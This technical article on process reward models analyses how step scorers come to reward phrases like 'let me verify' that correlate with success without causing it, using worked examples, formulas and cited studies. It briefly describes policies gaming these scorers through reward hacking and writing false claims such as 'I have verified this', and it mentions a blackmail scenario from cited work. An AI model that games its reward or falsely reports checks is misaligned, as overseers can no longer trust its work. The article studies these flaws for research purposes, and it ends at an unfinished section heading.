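# Spurious step-level rewards: how learned process scorers pick up phrases correlated with success

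## Step scorers and where their labels come from

Language models solve mathematical problems by writing out their reasoning step by step before giving an answer. A step scorer is a second model that gives each step of such a solution a number, usually between 0 and 1, based on the problem and the steps before it. Researchers mostly call it a process reward model (PRM). Developers use it to rank finished solutions, to guide unfinished ones, and to supply the reward when they train the solving model further.

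Anything the scorer rewards by mistake can affect everything the scorer is used for. If the training labels record whether solutions succeeded, the scorer may learn to favour phrases that are common in successful solutions, such as "let me verify", even where deleting them would not change the result. The extent of this problem depends on what the labels measure.

The model that writes the solutions is the policy, and a prefix is the problem together with the solution up to a given step. Suppose that pencils come in packs of 3, that a pack costs 2 euros, and that the policy has to find the price of 12 pencils. It might write the following, with the scores (invented, like all numbers for this example) in brackets:

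1. 12 pencils make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. (0.98)
2. At 2 euros a pack, that is 4 × 2 = 6 euros. (0.12)
3. Checking the product, 4 × 2 is 8, so the answer is 8 euros. (0.80)

An outcome reward model, the simpler alternative, reads the whole solution and returns a single number. That number would probably be high for the pencil solution, since the answer is right, and it would not single out step 2. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a real example from a Hungarian national exam. Their outcome scorer gave 0.84 to a solution with a wrong answer and 0.73 to one with the right answer. Their step scorer gave 0.53 to the line where the wrong solution first went astray and 0.38 to its last line, while every line they print from the other solution scored at least 0.85. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) attribute the advantage of step scorers to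 easier credit assignment, because a scorer trained only on the fact that a long solution failed must still infer where it went wrong.

In symbols, a step scorer computes $r_i = R(p, s_1, \dots, s_i)$ for a problem $p$ and steps $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The usual training loss, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, is the cross-entropy between scores and labels:

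$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right]$$

Training pushes $r_i$ towards the label $y_i$, whatever $y_i$ happens to record.

### Two meanings of a step score

A label can record either step validity or success probability. A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Its success probability is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, where a rollout is a completion sampled from the prefix that ends with that step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name "process reward model" for a scorer of validity and calls a scorer of success probability a "value model". Much of the literature uses one name for both.

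Validity labels and success labels can rank the same steps differently. Suppose the policy had opened with "One pencil costs 2/3 of a euro". That is valid, but a small model may well round it to 0.67, multiply by 12 and get 8.04. Step 2 of the solution above is false, but a policy that tends to recheck its products will often recover from it. The first of these steps therefore gets the higher validity label, while the second may get the higher success label. Success probability also depends on both the policy and the step, so a stronger policy would change the label even if the solution stayed the same.

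*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of the second meaning, in which a step's reward is how much the step changes the expected outcome. A correct first step on an easy problem then gets roughly zero reward, because the policy would have succeeded anyway.

### Sources of labels

The most direct source of step labels is human annotation. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators label the steps in solutions that a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They released about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions as PRM800K. A step was neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The labels therefore reflect more than validity. However, the team counted neutral steps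 as positive when scoring, which mostly removes the distinction between the two, so a sentence that only announces a check would presumably count as a good step.

PRM800K's annotators saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and for most of the data they stopped labeling at the first negative step. The dataset is far from a random sample of the policy's solutions. The team deliberately showed annotators wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly, and only 14.2% of the solutions in the set reach the correct final answer.

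Human marks are expensive, and Wang and colleagues replaced them with rollouts. From each prefix a model, the "completer", writes $N$ completions with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and a program compares these with the known answer $a^*$. The hard label asks whether any completion got there, the soft label how many did:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for some } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

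Wang and colleagues used 8 rollouts per step. If 3 of them succeed, the step gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375.

The hard label can mark a false step as correct, and this becomes more likely as $N$ grows. If the completer recovers from a false step one time in ten, the step has a $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, chance of getting a 1 with 4 rollouts and about a 57% chance with 8. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they hand-checked 160 steps from a set of grade-school problems. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts and became less accurate with more, while soft labels moved closer to the human marks as $N$ rose. Both kinds of label still produced scorers of about the same quality, and the team trained with the hard ones for convenience.

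Rollouts require computation instead of paid annotators. A ten-step solution with 8 rollouts per step needs 80 completions, and Yuan and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome scorer. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) still uses rollouts, applying them to software testing and labeling each step by comparing its rollout score with that of the prefix before it. For the first step, and for any step after a prefix from which no rollout succeeded, it uses an absolute threshold of 0.5 instead. Human checkers corrected 46 of 450 such labels.

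A third source of labels is a language model that reads the solution and judges each step. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the other two by training a scorer on each kind of label. They tested the scorers on choosing the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first false step or reporting that there is none.

| Labels | Training examples | ProcessBench (average F1) | Best of 8 (average accuracy, %) |
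|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The order of the scorers reverses between the two tests, roughly as expected if scorers learn success probability from rollout labels, which helps in choosing answers, and validity from human marks, which helps in finding errors. But the differences in the last column are around a point, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2, better than any of the scorers. The comparison between the judge and the rollouts is cleaner because only those two labelled the same solutions.

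Judges also have weaknesses. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that changing a few words of the judge's instructions could move its F1 by 3 to 4 points, and that some judges looped or tried to solve the problem from scratch. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a scorer for models that search documents before they answer, reports 84% agreement between its judge and human annotators on 50 solutions. In a second audit, by a stronger model, agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect) was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and 0.12 on intermediate reasoning, where phrases such as "let me double-check" appear. Intermediate reasoning made up only a tenth of that audit.

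Steps in a proof can be labeled by a stricter test. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a line of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and labels the step by whether Lean accepts the line. This comes close to testing validity, but the translation into Lean is the weak point. In one of the paper's examples, the mathematics is sound, but the code names a library lemma in a form that the installed version rejects, so the step is labeled a misapplied theorem.

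The easiest way to label steps is to give every step a 1 if the final answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome scorer this way, using the same target at every token. This is the rollout estimate with $N = 1$, since a finished solution is one rollout from each of its own prefixes. Averaged over enough solutions that share a prefix, these labels would recover the probability of success from that prefix. In practice a given prefix rarely occurs twice, so the scorer has to generalise from features that many prefixes share, such as wording.

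For the pencil solution, with invented rollout counts, the labels would come out like this:

| Step | PRM800K rules | Right rollouts (of 8) | Hard | Soft | Outcome copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs | positive | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 × 2 = 6 euros | negative | 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Checking: 4 × 2 is 8 | unmarked | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Rewards without step labels

Yuan and colleagues dispense with step labels altogether. They define the score of a whole solution $y$ as a log-ratio between two language models,

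$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta$ is a constant. Training on outcome labels alone makes $r(y)$ high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest. Since a language model's probability for a text is a product over its parts, the logarithm splits into a sum, and step $t$ has its own share:

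$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

In words, a step earns reward to the extent that training on outcomes has made it more probable.

Why should this track anything useful about the step? Yuan and colleagues show that the sum of the shares up to step $t$, which they write $q_t$, satisfies

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_{\le t})}\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

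The proof uses the fact that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Averaging this ratio over completions from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels that model's probability for the completion. The probabilities that $\pi_\theta$ gives to all completions add up to one, so only the ratio for the prefix remains. So $q_t$ behaves like an average over rollouts but requires no sampling. It approaches the plain mean, as in the soft label, when $\beta$ is large, and the maximum, as in the hard label, when $\beta$ is small.

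The identity holds for any pair of models, however, and it averages the learned score $r$, not actual success. If $r$ is too high on solutions that contain some phrase, that error carries over to $q_t$. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises the related concern that training fits the ratio only on complete solutions, while the scorer has to grade prefixes.

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses the log-ratio in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it uses outcome labels alone to compute a reward, during training, for every token of the policy's latest solutions. Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle work without even outcome labels. It fits a reward that scores expert solutions above the policy's own, but that reward could reflect either the experts' reasoning or their style.

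Work from 2025 and 2026 uses all the main label sources, often in combination. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Khalifa and colleagues sampled written-out checks from a reasoning model and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. This filter tested the verdicts but not the reasoning that led to them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from outcomes.

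*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a fifth of PRM800K with outcome labels and uses outcome copying as a baseline. Gan, Zhou and colleagues object to the convention of stopping labeling at the first error, because current reasoning models often go back and correct their errors. For each step, their scorer estimates the chances that it breaks a sound solution and that it repairs a broken one. Step 3 of the pencil solution repairs a broken one, but PRM800K's rules would leave it unlabeled.

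### From step scores to a decision

Comparing whole solutions requires an aggregation rule that turns many step scores into one. Four are common, and on the pencil scores of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.80 they disagree widely:

- The mean gives 0.63.
- The minimum, 0.12, treats a solution as no better than its worst step.
- The product, 0.09, is the probability that every step is right, if each score is the probability that its step is right given that the earlier ones are.
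- The last step gives 0.80 and ignores everything before it.

Lightman and colleagues preferred the product of the step scores to the minimum, but the choice made little difference. They solved 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They note that the product slightly disfavours long solutions. An extra step can never raise the product or minimum of scores between 0 and 1, but it can raise their mean. Wang and colleagues used the minimum, as did Yuan and colleagues. The minimum may reflect the whole chain less than it appears to, since Zhang and colleagues found that in existing scorers the lowest score often fell on the final answer step.

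The simplest use of the aggregated score is best-of-$N$ selection, where the policy generates $N$ solutions and the scorer picks the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A common variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

Guided search applies the scorer earlier. The policy proposes several next steps, the scorer grades the resulting prefixes, and the program extends only the best of them. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation* keeps three prefixes in each round. A misjudged step does more harm in guided search than in best-of-N selection, because the program never completes the prefixes it discards.

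The third use is reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward used to train the policy. Wang and colleagues gave a reward at the end of each step and raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome scorer, the same model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, so their results apply only to selection. Selection can only choose among texts the policy already writes, but a policy in training can learn to use high-scoring phrases more often.

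## What makes a step reward spurious

A higher score for a step that contains "let me verify" may be justified. We can check this by comparing how much the phrase changes the score with how much it changes the result.

Take a collection of prefixes after which a verification phrase, meaning wording that announces a check, could appear. For each prefix $h$, write the next step twice, as $s^+$ with the phrase and as $s^-$ without it, and keep everything else the same. The score effect of the phrase is the average difference in the output of the scorer $R$:

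$$\Delta_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(h, s^+) - R(h, s^-)\,\right]$$

The outcome effect is the average difference in success probability, written $V^\pi(h,s)$ for the policy $\pi$:

$$\Delta_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,V^\pi(h, s^+) - V^\pi(h, s^-)\,\right]$$

The reward for a phrase is spurious if adding the phrase changes the score and the probability of success by different amounts. Suppose that adding "let me verify" raises the average score from 0.60 to 0.75. If the probability of success stays at 0.60, the whole increase of 0.15 is spurious. If it rises to 0.65, then 0.10 of the increase is spurious. Penalties can be spurious too, for example if a scorer marks down "hmm" although the word does not make success less likely.

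A scorer can reward a word correctly on average but wrongly in particular contexts. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes passages that merely reaffirm earlier work from other kinds of reflection. Policies tend to begin the reaffirming passages with a "wait" to which they gave a low probability. Blocking "wait" wherever its probability was low shortened the solutions without hurting performance. The same word can therefore be unnecessary in one place and useful in another. A scorer could score the unnecessary uses too high and the useful ones too low, while its average score for the word still matched the word's average value. Anyone who claims that a reward is spurious should specify which prefixes the claim covers.

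### Success, validity and the scale of the scores

Subtracting a phrase's effect on success from its effect on the score makes sense only if the scorer is a calibrated predictor of success, so that, for instance, 80% of rollouts from prefixes scored 0.8 succeed. If the score is instead the square of the success probability, a phrase that raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the score from 0.36 to 0.49. The score rises by 0.13 and the probability by 0.10, so 0.03 of the increase looks spurious even though the scorer ranks every prefix correctly. The comparison works without calibration only when a phrase leaves the success probability of every prefix unchanged, because any scorer whose output depends on success probability alone must then leave the score unchanged.

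For a scorer of validity, the success probability is replaced by a validity label $c(h,s)$, which is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a step's validity on the assumption that the earlier steps are correct. The reward is spurious if $\Delta_R$ differs from the average change in $c$. This version is easier to apply because many edits are label-preserving, meaning that they don't change the correctness of the steps or the answer. For these edits, the average change in $c$ is zero, so any average score effect is spurious, and no rollouts need to be sampled.

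A phrase can also be a whole step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) interprets each score as the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, as the product rule requires. Under this interpretation, a step that says only "let me verify" should score 1, because it contains nothing that could be wrong, and it should not change the scores of later steps. If it raises them, the reward is spurious even though the phrase's own score is correct.

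Whether a phrase deserves reward can depend on what the scorer is meant to measure. "Let me check that product" does not make a step more valid, but it may lead the policy to find an error. If it does, a scorer that estimates the probability of success should reward the phrase, while one that judges validity should not.

Which version applies depends on what the scorer is meant to measure, and the training labels are an imperfect guide to what it does measure. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to mathematics and programming problems and had human raters, helped by automatic checkers, judge the intermediate steps. They then ran two step scorers on the solutions. Both scorers' outputs correlated much more strongly with the correctness of the final answer than with the soundness of the steps, even though one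 scorer was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Unsound solutions that reached the right answer scored about as high as sound ones. This is a serious fault in a scorer meant to measure validity, but it doesn't show whether wording is the cause, because the scorers also had access to the final answer.

### The phrase, the check and the reported result

"Let me verify" often arrives together with an actual check and with a statement of what the check found. Any of the three can occur without the others. In the pencil example, where the policy has just written "4 × 2 = 6 euros", it could continue in several ways:

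| Continuation | Phrase | Act of checking | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me check that product." | yes | not yet | none |
| "4 × 2 is 8, so the answer is 8 euros." | no | yes | true |
| "Checking the product, 4 × 2 is 8." | yes | yes | true |
| "I have verified this." | yes | no | false |

Deleting the whole third continuation removes the phrase, the recalculation and the correct number together, so the score should fall. Deleting only "Checking the product" isolates the effect of the phrase, and the score should not change.

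In practice, policies do separate checking their work from writing the words that signal it. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), Wang, Feng and colleagues stopped policies from writing 17 words, including "wait", "check", "double-check" and "verify", by making their probability negligible. Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and substituted its numerical solution into both original equations. Without the ban, it had gone through essentially the same algebra five times, writing "let me check again" in between.

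A model can also write a genuine self-check that has no influence on its answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in the earlier part of a solution, left a correct self-check in place, and asked the policy for its answer. In some cases the answer followed the corrupted steps instead of the correct check. Shifting the policy's internal activations in a direction associated with using a step recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases. So a scorer that gives credit for a genuine, correct check may be accurate about the validity of the text but not about its effect on the answer.

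### Fixed and resampled deletion

After deleting a phrase from a solution, the experimenter can keep the text that follows unchanged (fixed deletion) or have the policy regenerate it from the edited prefix (resampled deletion). Fixed deletion measures how the scorer responds to the wording, while resampled deletion also includes how the phrase affects what the policy writes next.

The difference can be written out exactly. Let $w$ be the phrase, $c$ the text after it, including the final answer, and $R$ the score of the whole solution. The total effect of the phrase on the score splits into two parts:

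$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h,w)} R(h,w,c) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)} R(h,c)}_{\text{resampled deletion}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h,w)}\left[R(h,w,c) - R(h,c)\right]}_{\text{fixed deletion}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h,w)} R(h,c) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)} R(h,c)}_{\text{change in the later text}}$$

The equation holds because the right-hand side adds and subtracts the average score of solutions that the policy wrote after the phrase, scored once the experimenter has cut the phrase. The fixed-deletion term should be zero because the final answer is part of $c$ and stays the same, so cutting the phrase cannot change whether the solution is right. The last term may be positive for good reason, since the later text really is better if the phrase prompts checks that catch errors.

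A scorer that grades unfinished solutions has no later text to hold fixed, so it can correctly reward a phrase for predicting a check. In the pencil example, 3 of 8 rollouts reached the right answer after "4 × 2 = 6 euros". Suppose that 6 of 8 do so once the policy has added "Let me check that product." A success scorer is then correct to raise its score from 0.375 to 0.75. The same increase would be spurious if the scorer could already read the recalculation in the next line, because the phrase would no longer help predict whether a check follows.

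When a phrase is deleted and the policy resamples from that point, it may write the phrase again. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares two sets of 100 rollouts. One set continues from a given sentence. The other starts just before it and keeps only rollouts in which the policy replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, judged by the similarity of the sentences' embeddings. The deleted content may still come back several sentences later, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the resampling until it no longer does. In a scenario in which policies could resort to blackmail, the simpler measure gave all kinds of sentence roughly equal importance, while the stricter one rated sentences that set out a plan as more important than the rest.

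For verification phrases, the choice between these procedures determines whether the experiment measures the effect of the phrase or the effect of checking. If the policy checks its work even without the phrase, ordinary resampled deletion will show almost no effect on the outcome, which is the right result for the phrase. The stricter procedure also removes the later checks, so it comes closer to measuring the value of checking.

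Inserting a phrase by hand can also make its effect look smaller than it is. Macar and colleagues compared sentences that the policy produced at a given point with sentences written by hand or taken from other solutions. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11% of the policy's own, and they also had smaller effects on the final decision. Their main experiments concern decisions rather than mathematics, but if the pattern carries over, an experimenter who pastes "let me verify" into solutions will underestimate the phrase's effect on the outcome and may call a deserved reward spurious.

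### Whether verification text changes answers

A scorer that favours verification text would seldom be far wrong if such text usually corrected mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what reasoning models do after they reach a first answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every place where a solution reached a candidate answer, and human raters accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The text between two successive candidates counted as a reflection.

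More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

These percentages understate the value of checking, because most first answers were already right and left nothing to correct. For a fairer comparison, Kang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with a small detector that stopped it at its first candidate answer. On MATH-500, the easiest set, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%. Stopping early left 5.6% of the answers wrong, so continuing past the first answer had corrected more than half of those errors, net of any it introduced. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%, so continuing had corrected about a sixth of the errors. Some of the loss probably comes from the detector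 stopping too early. Even so, the average loss of 3.8 points is too large for a policy's developer to ignore, although stopping early used 30% fewer tokens.

Other experiments measure when a policy internally commits to an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a policy's inner layers assigned to the correct answer after each step, and counted the policy as committed once this passed 0.3. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the internal commitment and the written solution agreed on only 62% of steps. The most common mismatch, 58% of those detected, was a step written after the internal probability had stopped changing.

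In 314 solutions with such steps, the committed answer never changed during one of them. This is limited evidence, because Li and colleagues had selected the steps for their lack of internal change. A separate test provides stronger evidence. When they replaced the text of the steps with other text, final accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Much deliberate-looking text is evidently unnecessary, though they did not report a separate figure for text that announces or performs a check.

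Zhao and colleagues measured the influence of single steps on the answer, whatever their position. They made a perturbed copy $s'$ of each step $s$ by slightly changing the numbers in it, then cut the solution off at that point and asked for a final answer. With $y^*$ for the answer the policy gave after its full solution, $q$ for the problem and $C$ for the earlier steps, the effect of the step is

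$$\text{ATE}(C) = P(y^* \mid q, C, s) - P(y^* \mid q, C, s')$$

They computed this twice, once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps also perturbed, to test whether the step was enough on its own to produce the answer. A step's score is the average of the two absolute values. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these "decorative" steps were self-checks, but most were intermediate calculations. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy.

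This measure differs from the outcome effect in several ways. It is based on the policy's own answer, right or wrong, and it uses absolute values, which don't distinguish help from harm. The edits change numbers, so the results apply more to calculations and checks than to the phrases that introduce them. Because the policy has to answer immediately, the measure also leaves out any benefit from a step that would have led to a useful check later.

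Bogdan and colleagues show how much that last point can matter. They chose ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's solutions) solved between 25% and 75% of the time. When they forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. When they resampled the rest of the solution instead, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on earlier work, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

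One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The policy first got 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 12 the policy wrote that it would recheck, and in sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. The expected accuracy had been falling through sentence 12 and rose steeply at sentence 13, so the improvement came with the start of the new calculation, not with the announcement of a recheck. Forced answers do not show the role of sentence 13 at all. The policy later rechecked its decimal and binary conversions and confirmed its existing result both times.

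These results conflict less than they first appear to, because Kang and colleagues looked only at text after a first answer, while Bogdan and colleagues looked only at sentences before the policy had settled, on problems where it was unsure. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the influence of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. In one of its examples, the experimenters changed "3 more apples" to "7 more apples" in the middle of a solution. A policy may ignore the change, carry the false number through to the answer, or write verification text that corrects it, such as "Wait, the problem says she buys 3."

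The most direct evidence on the words themselves comes from Wang, Feng and colleagues, who banned "wait" and related words in three models trained by reinforcement learning and tested them on three sets of competition problems. Across the nine comparisons, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of under 3 points to a gain of 6, and solutions became 13% to 31% shorter. The smaller differences could be noise, since each AIME has only 30 problems. For smaller, distilled Qwen3 models, the same ban lowered accuracy by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The ban also covered "but", "however" and "now", so the experiment does not isolate the effect of verification phrases.

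On this evidence, a verification phrase usually has an outcome effect near zero when it follows a settled answer, but it can have a substantial effect when the policy has not yet settled on an answer and the problem is difficult for it. A scorer that gives both phrases the same reward must be wrong about at least one of them.

### The objection that a phrase is evidence

A defender of the scorer can reply that a phrase can predict success without causing it. The scorer is trained to estimate the label from the text as accurately as possible. If solutions that contain "let me verify" succeed more often, ignoring the phrase would make the scorer less accurate.

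The objection is correct but limited, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the policy solves 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. It writes "let me verify" in 80% of its solutions to easy problems and 20% of its solutions to hard ones, but the phrase has no effect on success. Difficulty is then a confounder because it influences both the wording and the success, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Making the phrase more common on easy problems is realistic, since Kang and colleagues found that policies return to their answers more often on easier problems.

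Solutions with the phrase succeed in $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of cases, and solutions without it in 58%. A scorer that cannot judge difficulty should therefore give scores of 0.82 and 0.58. Such a scorer is perfectly calibrated, and its training labels may be flawless, but its score effect is 0.24 while the outcome effect is zero. Calibration puts the two effects on the same scale but does not make them equal, because it applies to solutions as the policy wrote them, not to edited ones.

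This scorer is fine for forecasting how many solutions are right when none have been selected by score, but using it to select solutions causes problems. In best-of-$N$ selection, all the candidates answer the same problem, so they have the same difficulty and the phrase gives no further information about it. With eight candidates, a hard problem has at least one solution with the phrase $1 - 0.8^8 = 83\%$ of the time, an easy problem almost always has one, and the scorer picks that solution. Only about 72% of the selected solutions with the phrase are right, although each has a score of 0.82. The bonus for the phrase can also outweigh real evidence. If a visible arithmetic error lowers a solution's score by 0.2, a solution with both the error and the phrase still beats one with neither.

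Rewarding the phrase during training removes what is left of its correlation with success. A policy that learns to write "let me verify" in every solution raises its average score from 0.70 to 0.82 but still solves 70% of the problems. An outcome effect instead measures how adding the phrase changes the outcome, which is relevant to training because training leads the policy to add it.

The reply also has limits. A policy may write "let me verify" more often when an attempt is going well. The phrase then distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem, so best-of-$N$ selection can benefit from it even though the phrase doesn't cause success. That advantage disappears only when training changes how the policy uses the phrase. A scorer that can estimate the problem's difficulty would gain little from the phrase, so a large effect on the score partly reflects information the scorer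 fails to extract from the rest of the text.

A spurious step reward can rest on a real and stable correlation, so "spurious" here does not mean a statistical mistake. The reward becomes harmful when a developer uses the score for selection or training.

### Three difficult cases

The first example is a check that is true but redundant. After "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs", the policy adds "To check, 4 packs of 3 make 12 pencils." The sentence is valid, and all 8 rollouts succeed with or without it, so it deserves a high score whether the scorer judges validity or predicts success. That score alone is not evidence of a spurious reward. The reward would be spurious if the check raised the score of the next step, the false "4 × 2 = 6", say from 0.12 to 0.30, because the check has no bearing on that multiplication.

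A false "I have verified this" after "4 × 2 = 6 euros" affirms an error and may discourage the policy from going back, so that perhaps only 1 rollout in 8 succeeds instead of 3. The outcome effect is then negative, and a scorer that raises the score for the sentence has the wrong sign. After a correct step, the same sentence does the mathematics no harm. It is still untrue if the policy made no check, but neither validity, in the sense of sound inference, nor success probability measures that kind of honesty. A developer who wants the scorer to penalise the false claim has to include it in the labels. Even without such labels, the sentence does not justify a higher score.

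The last case is a phrase that helps one policy but not another. The ban on reflection words hurt the distilled Qwen3 models far more than the models trained by reinforcement learning, so a reward for those words could be justified for the distilled models and spurious for the others. Since success probability depends on the policy, a scorer trained on rollouts from one model can give spurious rewards when a developer applies it to another. The same can happen gradually during training, if the phrase comes to help the policy less. A step's validity doesn't depend on the policy, so a validity scorer should treat the words the same whichever model wrote them.

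### Label noise, length bias and reward hacking

If label noise flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the step's wording, the expected label for a step with success probability $V$ becomes $\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)V$. This multiplies every difference between steps by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so a difference of zero stays zero. Such noise weakens the scorer's distinctions between steps but does not create a preference for a phrase. In the example with easy and hard problems, the reward is spurious even though the labels contain no errors.

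Errors that depend on the wording, however, can make the score effect larger than the outcome effect. For example, the false step with a 10% chance of recovery gets a positive hard label from 8 rollouts 57% of the time. If a verification phrase doubles the chance of recovery to 20%, the outcome effect is 0.10, but the label is now positive 83% of the time. A scorer that reproduces these labels perfectly has a score effect of 0.26.

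Length bias is a preference for longer solutions, whatever the additional text contains. Adding a phrase also adds words, so length bias is easy to confuse with a preference for the phrase itself. Replacing the phrase with neutral wording of the same length can separate them. If the score rises just as much, the scorer is responding to length. Averaging step scores can also favour longer solutions, even when no step is misjudged. For example, adding a fourth, harmless step with a score of 0.95 would raise the pencil solution's score from 0.63 to 0.71.

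Reward hacking occurs when a policy's score rises but the quality that the score is meant to measure does not. It happens during training, whereas a spurious step reward is a property of the scorer that an experimenter can measure on fixed texts before training begins. A policy may never learn to use the phrase that its scorer scores too highly, and it may instead exploit a fault unrelated to how the scorer rates wording, such as a bug in the program that extracts the final answer.

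## How training teaches a scorer to reward a phrase

A scorer learns to reward a phrase when, on average, texts that contain the phrase have higher training labels. A variant of the example with easy and hard problems shows how big the reward can get. Suppose that the policy solves 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones. It writes "let me verify" in 70% of its solutions to easy problems and in 10% of its solutions to hard ones, and within each group the phrase has no effect on success. A thousand solutions, half to each kind of problem, then look like this:

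| Problems | With the phrase | Of these, right | Without the phrase | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 350 | 280 (80%) | 150 | 120 (80%) |
| Hard | 50 | 10 (20%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| All | 400 | 290 (72.5%) | 600 | 210 (35%) |

The phrase makes no difference in the first two rows but a large difference in the last, because easy problems account for 87.5% of the solutions with the phrase and only 25% of those without it. A scorer whose only input is whether the phrase is present minimises its training loss by giving 0.725 to solutions with the phrase and 0.35 to the others. The phrase therefore earns a bonus of 0.375 despite having no effect on success.

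### Why a scorer that reads the problem still uses the phrase

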